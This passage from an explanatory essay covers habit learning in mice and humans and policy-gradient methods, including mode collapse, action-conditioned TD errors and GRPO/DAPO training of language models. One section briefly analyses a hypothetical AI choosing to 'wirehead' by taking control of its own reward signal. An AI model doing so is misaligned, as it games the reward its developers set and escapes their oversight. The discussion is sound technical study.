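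This kind of learning does not need a reward prediction error, but it does need an action prediction error. Once the sound fully predicts the mouse's action, that error is zero and the habit stops growing stronger. A change in the reward would not restart the learning unless the mouse began to act differently.

Repetition alone also cannot teach a learner which action is right. In Greenstreet and colleagues' simulations, a learner with only the habit rule began by choosing left and right equally often and never improved. A learner driven by reward prediction errors mastered the task, and one with both systems mastered it faster. The habit rule began to help only after the reward system had made the choices consistent. The mice showed a similar sequence. Silencing the output neurons in the tail of the striatum had no significant effect early in training, and the effect grew consistently only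 after the mice chose correctly on more than 65 per cent of trials.

For habit to take over completely in their simulation, Greenstreet and colleagues had to assume that action tendencies learned from reward would decay while reward prediction errors were small. A run of fully predicted rewards would then change the policy by erasing the part learned from reward, while leaving the learner's estimates of how much reward to expect unchanged.

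Other laboratories think dopamine in the tail of the striatum signals threat. Mice release dopamine there in response to air puffs and loud noises, and when they begin to avoid something. Greenstreet and colleagues saw responses to threat in the same mice that showed the action signal. They suggest that two groups of dopamine neurons, which other researchers have distinguished genetically, may carry the two signals. Recording from each group separately during the tone task would test this.

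### Working memory and an outcome-blind habit

In the mice, a reward-learning system produced the good choices that repetition then strengthened. In people, those choices might come instead from working memory, the small amount of information that a person can keep actively in mind. *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* (Collins, 2025) analysed seven datasets from 594 people. In the main task, people saw a series of pictures and learned by trial and error which of three keys was correct for each. Each block had two to six pictures, each shown 10 to 15 times. People can easily hold two pictures and their keys in mind, but six are too many for most.

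Each picture had two wrong keys. Whenever a person pressed one, Collins counted how often they had already pressed it for that picture and how often they had pressed the other. Suppose someone has pressed the first wrong key for a picture of a cow twice and has never tried the second. If they have learned from those errors, their next error should be the second key.

With few pictures, people clearly avoided their earlier mistakes. With six pictures, this tendency disappeared in four of the five datasets that included blocks of that size. In two datasets, late in learning with large sets, people repeated old errors more often than they made new ones. A learner driven by reward prediction errors should repeat old errors less often than it makes new ones, because every failure lowers the stored value of the key that caused it.

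Collins then fitted models that combined working memory with a slower process. Even a slow process that ignored failures could not explain the data, because working memory still has some influence when there are six pictures and would have led people to avoid their mistakes to some degree. The slow process had to make people more likely to repeat those mistakes. The best model treated an incorrect outcome exactly like a correct one and strengthened whichever key the person had pressed, as the rule for the lever habit does. But Collins's version leaves the other keys unchanged instead of weakening them. Without weakening, any key that a person presses now and then will eventually approach full strength in a long experiment, so the rule distinguishes frequent from rare actions only for a limited time.

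The earlier formula for the average change in a habit shows how the mixture can learn. Take a picture with two possible keys, A and B, and use the version of the rule that weakens the unchosen action. Working memory controls half the choices and correctly recalls that A is right, while habit controls the rest and starts at h = 0.5. The probability of pressing A is 0.5 + 0.5h, so the average change in h is

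α(0.5 + 0.5h − h) = 0.5α(1 − h)

This is positive until h reaches 1. If α is 0.1, the average habit strength rises to 0.82 after 20 trials and 0.96 after 50. Habit alone would not improve on average, and working memory alone would fail as soon as there were too many pictures. When both operate, memory makes the right choice slightly more common, and habit preserves that advantage once the picture is no longer in memory. Reward affects the habit only through memory, so if memory wrongly favoured B, the habit would strengthen B just as readily.

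In Collins's simulations of a choice between two options, a habit process combined with a memory of the latest outcomes developed a policy much like that of a standard reward learner. An experiment with only two options may therefore not distinguish the two. With three keys, an experimenter can see which wrong key a person presses.

One objection is that people might have switched off gradual reward learning because the feedback was always accurate and made it unnecessary. Collins considers this unlikely, because researchers usually regard such learning as automatic. She also analysed data from 34 people who did a version in which the correct key succeeded only 92 or 77 per cent of the time. The combination of memory and habit unaffected by outcomes again fitted best. A model that added reward learning as a third component fitted worse but reproduced the pattern of errors, so she does not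 rule out reward learning. The brain may learn values that have little influence on choices in these tasks.

### How working memory can slow reward learning

Collins's earlier research points to a different interaction, in which working memory weakens reward learning by making rewards predictable. In papers from 2017 and 2018, she and her collaborators found smaller prediction-error signals in the brain when people could rely on working memory. In a later test, people remembered associations they had learned slowly better than those they had learned easily.

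The arithmetic resembles blocking, with memory in the role of the trained noise. Let Q be the stored value of pressing the correct key, which always earns 1. If Q alone supplies the expectation, the error is 1 − Q. With a learning rate of 0.1, Q rises from 0 to 0.65 over ten rewards. Now suppose that working memory already predicts the reward and supplies 80 per cent of the expectation. The error becomes

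1 − (0.8 × 1 + 0.2Q) = 0.2(1 − Q)

After ten rewards Q is only 0.18. The person performs perfectly while memory lasts, but has little to fall back on once it fades.

This earlier finding is hard to explain with habits that ignore outcomes. People press the correct key more consistently when there are few pictures, so a rule that counts presses predicts stronger habits in these easy blocks and better recall afterwards. Recall was in fact worse after those blocks. One could defend the habit account by supposing that habits form more slowly while memory guides choices, but the rule has no term for this. The later tests are some of the best evidence that a process driven by reward errors contributes to what people learn.

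### Reward-based explanations of habit

The editorial *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* describes the rival view that a habit is a stored action value learned from rewards and punishments. This view also explains why a sated rat keeps pressing a lever, since it learned the stored value when it was hungry. The classic test for a habit, whether an animal keeps responding after a food loses its appeal, therefore cannot distinguish between the theories.

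A better test is to stop the reward while the animal continues to act. With a learning rate of 0.1, ten unrewarded presses would reduce a stored value from 1 to 0.35, whereas the lever habit in the table would grow from 0.94 to 0.98. Animals eventually stop pressing an unrewarded lever, but this doesn't refute the habit rule, because a goal-directed system could stop the pressing and the habit would then fade from disuse. The experimenter would have to keep the animal pressing long enough to compare the two predictions.

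Large datasets of human choices give some support to both sides. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) studied 862 people who chose repeatedly among four options. Each option gave between 1 and 100 points, and the amounts drifted over time. The best conventional model, which combined stored values with a tendency to repeat or switch, correctly predicted 60.6 per cent of choices by people who were not in its training data. Replacing its equations with small neural networks in the same structure hardly improved its predictions. A model with separate memories for past rewards and past actions reached 68.3 per cent, the same as an unrestricted neural network.

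The successful model supports Collins in two respects. It learns from actions separately from rewards, and it computes no reward prediction error. It converts each new reward directly into a value for the chosen option without subtracting the old value. But its reward memory still depends strongly on outcomes. The memory tracks both recent rewards and the longer history of rewards, and a reward could alter its response to later ones for several dozen trials. Some of its internal variables rise a little after large rewards and fall a little after small ones, so the memory still does something like gradual reward learning.

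People's responses to rising and falling rewards help explain why the conventional model did poorly. Suppose someone receives 40 and then 60 points from one option, or 80 and then 60. A standard learner that starts at 50 with a learning rate of 0.5 would value the option at 52.5 after the rise and 62.5 after the fall, so it would be more likely to choose the option again after the fall. Eckstein and colleagues found that people chose the same option again more often after a rise.

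Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, used a language model to write and improve short programs that predict choices. For people choosing among four options, the programs worked as well when the latest reward overwrote the chosen option's value. For fruit flies, the programs kept an ordinary error-driven update with a changing learning rate. Reward prediction errors may therefore play a larger role in simple choices in some species than in others.

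The same preprint also reports a result that is hard to explain by gradual habits. After a long run of one choice, a single different choice seemed to erase people's tendency to return to it. Under the habit rule, one different choice would lower a habit strength of 0.94 only to 0.85. People in such tasks may repeat an option as a deliberate strategy and then abandon it. That would produce choice perseveration (a tendency to repeat recent choices) without a slowly formed habit. Eckstein and colleagues' participants also made runs of nearly seven identical choices on average, mixed with short sequences in which they tried all four options in turn. Other tasks do suggest that the tendency to repeat builds up more slowly. According to *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task*, repetition that did not directly depend on past rewards reduced the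 influence of goal-directed control.

Much of this research comes from overlapping groups. Kevin Miller, who co-wrote *Habits without Values*, also worked on the studies by Eckstein and by Kasenberg. The case for value-free habits would be stronger if researchers who favour reward-error models found the same patterns in new experiments.

### Whether a stronger habit is a changed value

Habit strength, H, is part of the policy, not a stored value, and it can grow even as the animal comes to value the outcome less. For example, mice that received stimulation in the tail of the striatum repeated a choice more often but did not seek out the place where the stimulation occurred. The mice took similar paths after a large natural response, which suggests that they had learned to make a particular movement when they heard a particular sound.

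Such a change can last. Greenstreet and colleagues cite work on the equivalent brain region in primates, where associations between stimuli and actions survived for more than 100 days without reinforcement. But value drift requires a lasting change in what an agent pursues, and an agent that repeats a movement may not be pursuing anything. Moving a rat's starting point would help separate habit from pursuit. A rat with a habit of turning left will still turn left from the new position, even if the food is now on the right, while a rat that pursues the food will change its route.

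A policy learned by repetition can pass this test if it covers enough situations. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, built an artificial agent with a control policy π, which pursues reward, and a simpler default policy π₀, which learns to predict what the control policy does. Training maximises

E[R] − λ[L(π₀) + L(π|π₀)]

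Here R is the total reward and λ sets the importance of simplicity. L(π₀) measures the complexity of the default policy. L(π|π₀) measures how far the control policy departs from the default, and plays a role similar to an average action prediction error. The default policy learns to reproduce common behaviour in a simple form, which helped the agent learn related tasks faster than an agent with no default policy.

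In one simulation, a cue indicated which of two locations the agent should reach, one of which was the target more often. The complete agent followed the cue. When Moskovitz and colleagues removed the control policy, which had learned from reward, the agent ignored the cue and always went to the more frequent target, wherever it started. The remaining default policy had learned only by compressing the control policy's behaviour. An observer would reasonably conclude that this agent wanted to be at the familiar location. Repeatedly reaching a goal by different routes can therefore produce value drift, but the mouse's habit of turning towards a port is much weaker evidence of such drift.

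## A two-choice learner that already knows what each choice pays

A habit can strengthen even when rewards are fully predicted, because the habit rule has no reward term. Policy-gradient learning does use reward, but its policy can also keep changing after the learner knows exactly how much reward each action gives, because the baseline is an average over actions.

### One baseline for two actions

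In *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* (2023), Alex Turner and Michael Einhorn, writing as TurnTrout and MichaelEinhorn, describe a program that makes a single choice, which is how to complete the phrase "We had a". The word "wedding" earns a reward of 1 and "party" earns 0.5. The program uses a softmax policy, meaning that it keeps a number called a logit for each word, and a word's probability is proportional to e raised to the power of its logit. With two words, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits. The words are equally likely when their logits are equal, and "wedding" is 90 per cent likely when its logit is 2.2 higher.

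If the program is equally likely to choose either word, the average reward is 0.75, so an exact baseline is also 0.75. "Wedding" then has an advantage of +0.25 and "party" −0.25. A program that has learned the reward for each word predicts both rewards correctly. The baseline is also correct, but it is the reward the program can expect before it has chosen a word.

If p is the probability of "wedding", the exact baseline is V = 0.5 + 0.5p. With a learning rate of η, the average update changes the difference between the logits by

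η[p(1 − V) − (1 − p)(0.5 − V)] = ηp(1 − p)

This is positive as long as both words have nonzero probability, so the policy never settles on a mixture. The table shows how the policy changes when η is 0.1.

| Probability of "wedding" | Exact baseline | Advantage of "wedding" | Advantage of "party" | Average updates needed from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.95 | +0.05 | −0.45 | about 130 |
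| 99% | 0.995 | +0.005 | −0.495 | about 1,080 |
| 99.9% | 0.9995 | +0.0005 | −0.4995 | about 10,100 |

Each tenfold reduction in the probability of "party" takes roughly ten times as many updates. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) shows more generally that when one action is best and the learner follows the exact average gradient, the gap between its average reward and the best action's average reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates.

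The errors average zero in every row of the table. At 90 per cent, for example, 0.9 × 0.05 and 0.1 × −0.45 cancel. The coin-flip learner's errors in the first section also averaged zero, and its estimate only wobbled. But here the positive errors always follow "wedding" and the negative ones always follow "party", so both push the policy towards "wedding".

The stored values of the two words stay at 1 and 0.5 throughout. The stored value of the situation rises from 0.75 towards 1, but only because the program chooses the better word more often. The preference for "wedding" can persist even if the developer later raises the reward for "party" to 1. Once the baseline has reached 1, both advantages are zero, and nothing moves a program that says "wedding" 99 per cent of the time back towards even odds.

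Turner and Einhorn's own version uses a learned baseline, which is set to the latest reward after every choice, and adds each advantage directly to the chosen word's logit. The baseline starts at 0, so a first "wedding" has an advantage of 1, which raises its probability to 73 per cent. If "party" comes next, the baseline is 1, the advantage is −0.5 and the probability of "wedding" rises to 82 per cent. A second "party" has an advantage of 0 and changes nothing. The baseline is now 0.5, so the next "wedding" has an advantage of 0.5 and its probability rises to 88 per cent. Every later switch between the two words raises it further.

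Turner and Einhorn object that one kind of event can provide unlimited reinforcement in this way. They would prefer a reward to change a network by a fixed amount. They attribute mode collapse, in which a policy concentrates on one or a few outputs, to the standard rule. But Turner adds that later evidence made him think training on human feedback was less responsible for mode collapse in language models than he had believed.

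### Subtracting the prediction for the chosen action

Their alternative, the action-conditioned TD error, replaces the value of the situation with the learned value of the chosen action:

δ = r + γV(s′) − Q(s,a)

Nothing follows the word, so the error is r − q, where q is the program's prediction for the word it chose. Suppose both predictions start at 0 and the prediction learning rate is 1, so each prediction moves all the way to the observed reward the first time its word is chosen. The first "wedding" adds 1 to its logit and the first "party" adds 0.5. Both predictions are then correct, so every later error is zero and the policy stops changing. The logits differ by 0.5, so the program chooses "wedding" about 62 per cent of the time.

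That figure depends on choices that have nothing to do with the rewards. The post notes that the prediction's learning rate should control the total amount of reinforcement, but it gives no formula. The following derivation is original here and not Turner and Einhorn's. Let qₙ be the prediction for a word before the program chooses it for the nth time, counting from zero, and let α be the prediction's learning rate. Each choice adds r − qₙ to the word's logit and also changes the prediction:

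qₙ₊₁ = qₙ + α(r − qₙ)

So each push on the logit equals the change in the prediction divided by α. When the pushes are added up, all the intermediate predictions cancel. Once the prediction has reached r, the total is

total push = (r − q₀)/α

q₀ is the starting prediction. The table assumes even odds at the start and that the learner chooses each word often enough for its predictions to become accurate.

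| Starting predictions for "wedding" and "party" | α | Total push on "wedding" | Total push on "party" | Final probability of "wedding" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 0 and 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 73% |
| 0 and 0 | 0.1 | 10 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 0.75 and 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 62% |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 38% |
| 1 and 0.5 | any | 0 | 0 | 50% |

In the last row, the program starts with correct predictions and learns no preference, however long training continues. In the row above it, the program starts with a correct prediction for "wedding" but underestimates "party", and it learns to prefer the word with the smaller reward. Under this rule, the learned preference depends on how far each reward exceeded its starting prediction, so the program learns to prefer the better action only if the starting predictions do not distort the comparison.

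The same cancellation holds at every moment, even when rewards are random. A word's logit always equals its starting value plus (q − q₀)/α, so the policy reflects the current predictions. One commenter asked whether the method was equivalent to training a network to predict the rewards and then converting the predictions into probabilities. Turner agreed that it was, for a learner that stores a separate entry for each action and starts with equal probabilities. The formula assumes the post's simplified update. In an ordinary policy-gradient step, the size of the push also depends on the current probabilities, so the pushes no longer add up to (q − q₀)/α.

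For this learner, then, the policy stops changing when the prediction errors stop. A more common way to keep a policy mixed is to add a bonus for randomness, or entropy, to the reward. If the bonus has a weight of 1, the best policy in the example also outputs "wedding" 62 per cent of the time, but this result does not depend on the program's initial predictions.

### How small a finite preference leaves the alternative

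Turner and Einhorn also consider an AI that can eat pizza for a reward of 10 or "wirehead" (take control of its own reward signal) for a reward of 100. It starts with a 99 per cent chance of wireheading. They argue that the action-conditioned error would prevent this chance from converging to 100 per cent, and they give the final probabilities as 0.02 per cent for pizza and 99.98 per cent for wireheading.

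These percentages do not follow from the post's rule. With starting predictions of 0 and a prediction learning rate of 1, pizza's logit gains 10 and wireheading's gains 100. The odds of wireheading rise from 99 to 1 to about 99 × e⁹⁰ to 1, and the probability of pizza falls to about 8 × 10⁻⁴². The published percentages would require the difference between the logits to grow by about 3.9, not 90. A smaller prediction learning rate would make the imbalance larger.

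The AI would also be unlikely to reach that policy. If it wireheads first, as it probably would, the logit for wireheading rises by 100 before the logit for pizza has risen at all. The probability of pizza falls to about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁶, so the AI would almost certainly never try pizza and receive the increase of 10. The logits are finite, as the post says, but the behaviour is indistinguishable from complete collapse. The post's other food example, with 10 for pizza and 11 for cookies, does give the stated probabilities of 27 and 73 per cent.

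A finite preference can also be too weak. One commenter gave the example of a robot that earns 0.1 for shelving a box correctly and −10 for potentially injuring a co-worker. Under the same assumptions, it would choose the dangerous action about once in every 24,000 choices. Another argued that once we know which of two things is better, such as ice cream or a slap in the face, we should almost always choose it. Turner replied that he thinks of reward as something that shapes an AI's decision-making, not as a statement of what is best, and that he doubts a useful line of reasoning needs unlimited reinforcement. Whether the action-conditioned error is an improvement therefore depends on whether the developer wants the reward to define the final behaviour or only influence it.

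### The prisoner's dilemma experiment

Einhorn tested the rule on a small three-layer transformer, the kind of network that underlies language models. It could output only "cooperate" or "defect", and in each round it played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. The reward was 2 for defecting after cooperating, 0.5 for cooperating twice in a row, −0.74 for defecting twice in a row and −1.76 for cooperating after defecting. At the experiment's discount rate, the best strategy was to alternate between the two moves.

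Einhorn first trained the network with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm that subtracts the value of the situation. Within 500 epochs (passes of training), the network alternated almost all the time. With the action-conditioned error, the network also learned to alternate, but then became less consistent. Over ten trials, the average probability of alternating rose above 90 per cent, then fell to about 70 per cent by epoch 10,000. In one trial, it swung between roughly 40 and 90 per cent.

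The network did avoid settling on one strategy, as Turner and Einhorn had predicted. It is less clear whether its final probabilities matched a softmax over the returns, as they had also expected. With a different set of payoffs, the less rewarding strategies kept gaining probability beyond their softmax levels. Turner and Einhorn suspect that the policy was heading towards equal probabilities, which would mean that it was losing what it had learned. The formula for a single choice does not explain such a decline, so the cause probably lies in something it leaves out, such as sequences of choices or weights that the network shares between situations.

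The results also changed with technical details, such as whether the program rescaled the advantages and which loss function it used to train its predictions. Einhorn had hoped to compare the two methods on pretrained language models playing text adventures, but the models did not learn to play. The experiment is preliminary evidence that the alternative prevents collapse in a small network, but there is no evidence yet that it would produce a useful policy in a large one.

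### Whether the learning rate or exploration is to blame

A commenter argued that the post had misdiagnosed the problem. In the commenter's view, the definition of the advantage is correct, and the baseline oscillates only because the program estimates it with a moving average whose learning rate never decreases. The commenter attributed mode collapse to insufficient exploration rather than to the oscillating baseline. A learner that updates greedily on what it has seen so far may never find out that another action is better.

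Turner replied that the oscillation did cause the collapse in his example. He agreed that a constant learning rate was a problem for the ordinary advantage, but noted that the action-conditioned error converged with the same learning rate.

The calculation with an exact baseline supports the commenter on one point and Turner on another. The program doesn't have to estimate the baseline, so the baseline doesn't oscillate, but the policy still moves towards certainty. Collapse therefore doesn't require oscillation, but this also means that a better learning rate for the baseline wouldn't prevent it. A developer could stop the policy from changing by reducing the policy's own learning rate quickly enough, but where it stopped would depend on the schedule of reductions.

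Poor exploration can't explain the collapse onto "wedding" either, because the program has tried both words and learned the reward for each. Exploration matters when the program hasn't tried the best action. Turner and Einhorn imagine that a longer answer, "party at Chuck-E-Cheese", gets a reward of 2. A program that already gets nearly 1 from "wedding" gives ordinary party answers a negative advantage, which makes it less likely to reach the longer answer. More exploration would correct that mistake, but the program would then collapse onto the new answer instead.

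### Equal rewards without a baseline

Now suppose that both words pay 1. With an exact baseline of 1, every advantage is zero and the policy does not move. Without a baseline, every choice reinforces itself. An ordinary policy-gradient step changes the difference between the logits by +2η(1 − p) after "wedding" and by −2ηp after "party". The average change is

p × 2η(1 − p) − (1 − p) × 2ηp = 0

The average step is zero at every value of p, but no individual step is zero. Suppose the learning rate is 0.5 and the program chooses "wedding" five times in a row. The probability of "wedding" rises from 50 to 62, 71, 76, 80 and then 83 per cent. Because each choice makes the same choice more likely next time, such a run has a probability of 13 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for five heads from a fair coin. A run of five "party" choices is equally likely, so about a quarter of such learners would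 strongly prefer one word after five choices, although the rewards gave them no reason to.

Most research on long-run behavior has looked at actions that give different rewards. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) gave the first proof that the sampled policy gradient reaches the best action with a constant learning rate, because the noise in the updates dies away by itself. *Small steps no more* (2025) extended this to any constant learning rate, however large, for a learner without a baseline. So the probability that the program in the original example says "wedding" would approach 1, even without a baseline.

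That proof assumes that no two actions have the same average reward, and the paper leaves ties as an open question. It does show that the learner never reaches a point after which it chooses only one action. For two actions with the same fixed reward, the answer follows from a standard theorem about random processes. The difference between the logits changes in bounded steps that average zero, so it must either converge to a finite value or swing without limit in both directions. It cannot converge, because at any finite value both words still have some probability, and choosing either produces a step of noticeable size. The program will therefore say "wedding" almost always at some times and "party" almost always at others, and will alternate between the two forever.

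These reversals take longer as the policy becomes more extreme. When "wedding" has a probability of 99.9 per cent, choosing it hardly changes the logits, and the program chooses "party" only about one time in a thousand. Someone who examined the program late in training would therefore probably find a strong preference and could easily mistake it for a settled one.

### Locking onto one action

Other update rules can make an accidental preference permanent. The natural policy gradient, which Mei and colleagues describe as the prototype for PPO and several other practical methods, divides the update for a chosen action by that action's probability, so the steps don't shrink as the policy becomes more certain. If both words earn a reward of 1, there is no baseline and the learning rate is 1, choosing "wedding" first adds 2 to its logit and raises its probability from 50 to 88 per cent. Choosing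 it again raises the probability to 96 per cent. Multiplying the probabilities along an unbroken run shows that about 41 per cent of such learners would say "wedding" every time, and another 41 per cent would always say "party". The average update is still the same for both words.

The same thing can happen when one action is better. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) studied a choice between rewards of 1 and 0 with a baseline below zero. Because the reward always exceeded the baseline, choosing either action made that action more likely. The paper proved that a learner using the natural policy gradient has a positive probability of choosing the worse action forever. In simulations with the baseline at −1, the share of learners that got stuck on the worse action rose from 5 to 14 to 22 per cent as the step size increased. Mei and colleagues later proved that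 without a baseline and with more than two actions, the method can lock onto any of them.

Chung and colleagues call a low baseline committal because it makes a learner stick with whatever it has tried. A high baseline has the opposite effect, because a reward below the baseline makes the chosen action less likely. Noise doesn't explain this difference. They compared baselines equally far above and below the least noisy one, which made the updates equally noisy, and only the lower baseline led learners to commit to the wrong action. In one problem with three actions, even the least noisy baseline could lead to the wrong action, while a noisier one always led to the best action.

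The usual baseline, the value of the situation, prevents this. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that it lets the sampled natural policy gradient reach the best action, and attributes this to less aggressive updates rather than less noise. Chung and colleagues also found that the learner converges on the best action with any bounded baseline if it samples every action often enough and corrects for the changed sampling. With either remedy, the policy still collapses onto a single action, but that action is the best one.

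The first section showed that a baseline has no effect on the average update, but this holds only for the next step from a given policy. The lower baseline shows why that isn't enough to predict which policy a learner will end up with. Each step changes which actions the learner samples, and those samples determine the following step, so learners with the same average update can end up with opposite policies.

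### Ties among several outcomes

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, make the stronger claim that maximising expected reward inevitably concentrates a policy on a few outcomes, even if the rewards are equal. For a softmax policy that follows the exact average gradient, they prove that the probabilities of any two outcomes change according to

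d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

where a is an outcome's advantage. They argue that a slightly more probable outcome receives a larger update because p multiplies its advantage. But if every outcome pays the same, every advantage is zero, so their equation predicts no change. The argument would work for a cruder rule that added the raw reward to the chosen word's logit. At 60 per cent "wedding", that rule would add 0.6 to "wedding" and 0.4 to "party" on average.

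Their claim does hold when several outcomes share the highest reward and another has a lower one. Suppose "wedding" and "party" each have a reward of 1, "funeral" has a reward of 0, and their probabilities are 50, 30 and 20 per cent. The baseline is 0.8, so "wedding" and "party" each have an advantage of 0.2. The logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities grows at a rate of 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.04. As "funeral" becomes rarer, the advantages shrink and the growth slows, but solving the equation shows that the ratio still increases without limit. The program develops a preference between two equally rewarded words because the third word's reward is below the baseline.

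Sinha and colleagues also describe the ratio's growth as exponential, but their equation gives much slower growth in the original example with rewards of 1 and 0.5. The odds of "wedding" eventually rise roughly in proportion to training time, which agrees with the 1/t result that Mei and colleagues report.

Sinha and colleagues' simplest experiment used a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. They trained the policy with an entropy bonus and a baseline computed from a group of sampled attempts. The policy found both destinations early but eventually went to the one with 35 paths nearly every time, which they attribute to the larger number of paths. However, if every attempt had reached one of the two destinations, the reward part of the update would have been zero. Attempts that ended elsewhere or the entropy bonus must have contributed,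 so the experiment does not show that equal rewards alone cause collapse.

Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the probability of its outcome. In the exact version, each outcome's probability settles in proportion to its reward. The original program would say "wedding" two-thirds of the time, and two words with equal rewards would return to even odds after any disturbance. Unlike the action-conditioned error, this method does not depend on what the program predicted at the start.

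In practice the learner has to estimate the probabilities, which Sinha and colleagues do by counting how often each outcome appears in a group of samples. In three reasoning tasks with many valid answers, a language model trained with their method found 44, 90 and 61 per cent of the answers, compared with 16, 32 and 10 per cent for the unmodified method. But *MIPS* (2026) reports that on a 64 × 64 grid, inverse probability scaling with small groups collapsed in a similar way to the unmodified method, although it covered more outcomes. A small group contains too few samples to estimate the probabilities of thousands of possible outcomes, so the correction becomes less reliable as the number of outcomes grows.

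## Language-model training when every sampled answer earns the same reward

The two-word program had an exact baseline because it had the reward for each word. A language model can write countless different answers to a mathematics problem, so its developers have to estimate its expected reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for its DeepSeekMath model, does this by having the model answer the same prompt several times and averaging the rewards. If all the answers earn the same reward, whether they are all correct or all wrong, the average equals every reward and the rewards produce no update.

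### How GRPO works

In the experiments below, the reward usually comes from a program that compares the model's final answer with the known solution and gives 1 or 0. For each prompt, GRPO goes through these steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers.
2. The checking program scores each one.
3. The training program subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the advantage of each answer: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation.
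4. The training program uses that advantage to update the probability of every token (a word or part of a word) in the answer.

PPO trains a second network to predict reward. GRPO omits this network, which saves memory and leaves no stored value to change, only a policy. The table shows the advantages in a group of eight sampled answers.

| Correct answers | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
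|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) points out that the advantage in a uniform group is strictly zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The formula in *OR Else* (2026) adds a small constant to the standard deviation, so the result is zero. The other values depend slightly on how the standard deviation is calculated. Dividing by seven instead of eight in the variance gives +0.35 and −2.47 for seven correct answers out of eight.

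Dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages about three times larger when seven of the eight answers agree. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that this gives more weight to questions whose answers vary little in correctness. As the model masters a prompt, a single mistake among eight answers still produces a large error, so the learning signal drops abruptly to zero when all eight are correct instead of fading smoothly.

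A group's rewards can be uniform even when the model's reward was not fully predictable. A model that solves a problem 90 per cent of the time will get all eight answers right in 43 per cent of groups. The group mean is then 1, so each answer has an advantage of zero. Subtracting the true expected reward of 0.9 would instead give each answer an advantage of +0.1. The advantage is zero because the program estimates the baseline from the same eight answers it is judging. At a success rate of 99 per cent, 92 per cent of groups are uniform, compared with fewer than 1 per cent at a success rate of 50 per cent.

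### Discarding uniform groups

Uniform groups are common. Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025) call the prompts that produce them zero-variance prompts in *No Prompt Left Behind*. When they trained two Qwen models on mathematics problems, these prompts made up roughly 30 to 99 per cent of each batch. Generating answers took about half of the training time, so much of that time was wasted.

The training system in *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, discards every group of answers that all earned the same reward, and draws more prompts until the batch contains only groups with mixed rewards. With the system's other improvements, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 42 per cent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Adding this filter raised the score to 50 per cent.

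If a uniform group contributes nothing, discarding it makes the average update larger and less noisy but cannot change its direction. The total push from correct answers and the total push from wrong ones grow by the same factor, about 1.8 for groups of eight with a success rate of 10 per cent. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) argues that on hard prompts the method strengthens the penalties for wrong answers more than the rewards for correct ones, which is true per answer. In the same example, the average penalty per wrong answer is 1.9 times as large after discarding, while the average reward per correct answer hardly changes. The totals still grow equally because the remaining groups contain a higher share of correct answers, 18 per cent instead of 10.

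Getting answers with different rewards requires the model to write more of them. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that sampling one prompt until there is both a right and a wrong answer takes 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 answers on average, where p is the success rate. That is 3 answers at 50 per cent, about 10 at 90 per cent and about 100 at 99 per cent. DAPO moves on to other prompts instead, but the model still has to write the answers that DAPO discards.

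Le and colleagues' results show how much this matters. The table averages their accuracy figures over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Treatment of uniform groups | Model with 1.7 billion parameters | Model with 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 31.1% | 49.9% |
| Discard them, with the same number of answers | 30.6% | 35.1% |
| Discard them, with the same number of updates | 32.9% | 49.6% |
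| Learn from them (RL-ZVP) | 33.9% | 55.1% |

With the same number of updates, the discarding method used three to five times as many answers as ordinary GRPO and still gained little or nothing. These results come from a team testing a rival method, but the extra sampling still matters when interpreting DAPO's eight-point gain. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) also found that discarding held back further improvement after accuracy peaked at around step 75. It attributes this to discarding sometimes removing all the correct answers and leaving only wrong ones to be compared with each other, but that explanation does not fit DAPO, which removes whole groups.

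### Learning from uniform groups

The last row of the table is Le and colleagues' own method, RL-ZVP, which replaces the zero advantages in uniform groups. For the token at position t in an answer, it uses

Aₜ = αHₜ if every answer was correct

Aₜ = −α(Hₘₐₓ − Hₜ) if every answer was wrong

Hₜ is the entropy of the model's choice at that point, which measures its uncertainty about the next token. Hₘₐₓ is the highest entropy in the answer, and α sets the strength of the update. The update makes correct answers more likely, especially where the model was least certain. It makes wrong answers less likely, but penalises uncertain choices least so that the model can still explore them.

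This update does not require a difference between the reward and a prediction. It compares each answer with a fixed standard, much as the two-word program did without a baseline. For correct answers, it also resembles the habit rule, which strengthens an action most when the action was unexpected. (Entropy is the average surprise of the tokens the model might choose.) Unlike a habit, the update depends on reward, because it reverses direction when the answers are wrong.

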